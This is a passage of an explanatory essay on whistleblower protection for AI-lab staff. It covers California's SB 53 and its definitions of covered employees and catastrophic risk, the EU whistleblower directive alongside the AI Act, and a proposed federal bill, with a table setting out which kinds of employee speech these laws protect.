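When a company plans to list on the stock market, American securities law also restricts how it may promote its shares before and during the sale, so its lawyers commonly tell staff to say little about the business. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks nevertheless made their statements about ten weeks before Anthropic listed. OpenAI's staff may face similar instructions until its planned listing in 2027.

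Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If Anthropic then told investors something false about its safety testing, an employee could report it under the act. But she couldn't safely take it to a newspaper, because in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had done so.

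### Whom California's law protects, and for what

In September 2025, California passed the first American law written for this problem. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives staff two kinds of protection, which differ in who can use them.

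Californian employees could already report violations of law, but SB 53 gives AI companies new legal duties, and every employee can report a breach of them. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so employees can now report their company for breaking what was once a voluntary promise. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

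"Covered employees" can also report a danger that breaks no law. The section, reproduced by FindLaw, protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. No contract can forbid these reports, but the section does not list the press or the public as recipients.

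Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

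Both definitions leave gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says most employees who work on safety are probably covered, but that a court might read the definition more narrowly. Jacob Coxon, who trained models, probably wouldn't have been covered. Contractors aren't covered either, though labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A cyberattack doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if a criminal directs a model to carry it out, however much damage it does.

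Suppose a covered employee knows that the testers asked for six weeks and got six days. If her company's framework promises at least four weeks of testing, she can report a violation. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, she probably can't. She must then show reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger, but the company skipped the tests that might have shown this. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because an employee could report them for breaking a precise promise.

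For someone who fears extinction, the difficulty is usually being specific about the danger, not showing that it is large enough. If she believes the race to superintelligence will probably end badly, she fears far more than 50 deaths, but her belief doesn't identify a danger in what her company is currently doing.

If a company punishes an employee for making a protected report, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's fine is only $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of a lawsuit.

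SB 53 doesn't protect staff who pass information to an outside safety researcher, however good their reasons. OpenAI suspected the three people it fired in 2026 of doing this. If they had also warned their managers of a catastrophic risk, and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those accused in them. This meets part of the second request in the "Right to Warn" letter. But LawAI found that an employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who is sincere but lacks reasonable cause has no claim under SB 53 if her name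 leaks.

### Europe and Washington

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive can protect people who disclose a breach to the public. It covers workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants, and it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. A whistleblower may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they haven't acted properly within three months, or six in some cases. She may also go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to think the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

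A whistleblower still needs a breach to report, but the AI Act makes one easier to find. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release that would be lawful elsewhere may be unlawful in the EU. The directive will be most useful to staff in cities such as Paris or Dublin. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract probably can't rely on it, and neither can one at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. British law does protect some disclosures about danger to health or safety, including a few made in public.

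US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. But it would protect only reports to federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company, so it would give no more help than SB 53 to someone who wanted to talk to a reporter.

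### Opinions and lawful recklessness

The table applies SB 53, and California's older law on reporting violations, to the four kinds of speech.

| What she says | Said in public | Reported to a manager or the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general may cause a catastrophe | No protection | No protection unless she links it to a specific danger at her company |
| The law should be stricter than her company wants | No protection, though another statute may help | Not a report of wrongdoing |
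| Her company released its last model recklessly | No protection | Protected if the release broke the law, or if she is covered and the danger was specific and catastrophic |
| The testers got six days | No protection | The same, even if she signed a confidentiality agreement |

The other statute, an old California law, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activity. State courts have read "political activity" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause, so the law might protect an engineer who argues for a ban on superintelligence. It is much less likely to protect her if she calls her own company reckless.

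So whistleblower law does little to protect opinions about risk. Staff can usually express them because their companies allow it, and a new chief executive could allow less. Reports of lawful but reckless conduct get more protection, provided the employee is covered and tells the right people. But LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. SB 53 also exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the public may never hear of them.

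In the decision model, a protected report gives an employee a further choice beside silence, public speech and exit. If she thinks the state will act, a report may do more good than an interview and preserve more of her influence. If she expects the state to ignore it, she is left with the other three choices. California's general whistleblower law offers one way around the secrecy of such reports, because it also covers employees who give information to a public body holding a hearing. A legislative committee that invited her to testify about a suspected violation could give her both legal protection and an audience.

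A contract could protect opinions better than these statutes do. A lab could promise every employee the freedom that Carlsmith negotiated, and add that it won't dismiss anyone for criticism of its decisions that reveals no secrets. A recruit the company badly wants could ask for these terms before signing. Staff who have already signed would have a better chance of getting them if they asked together.
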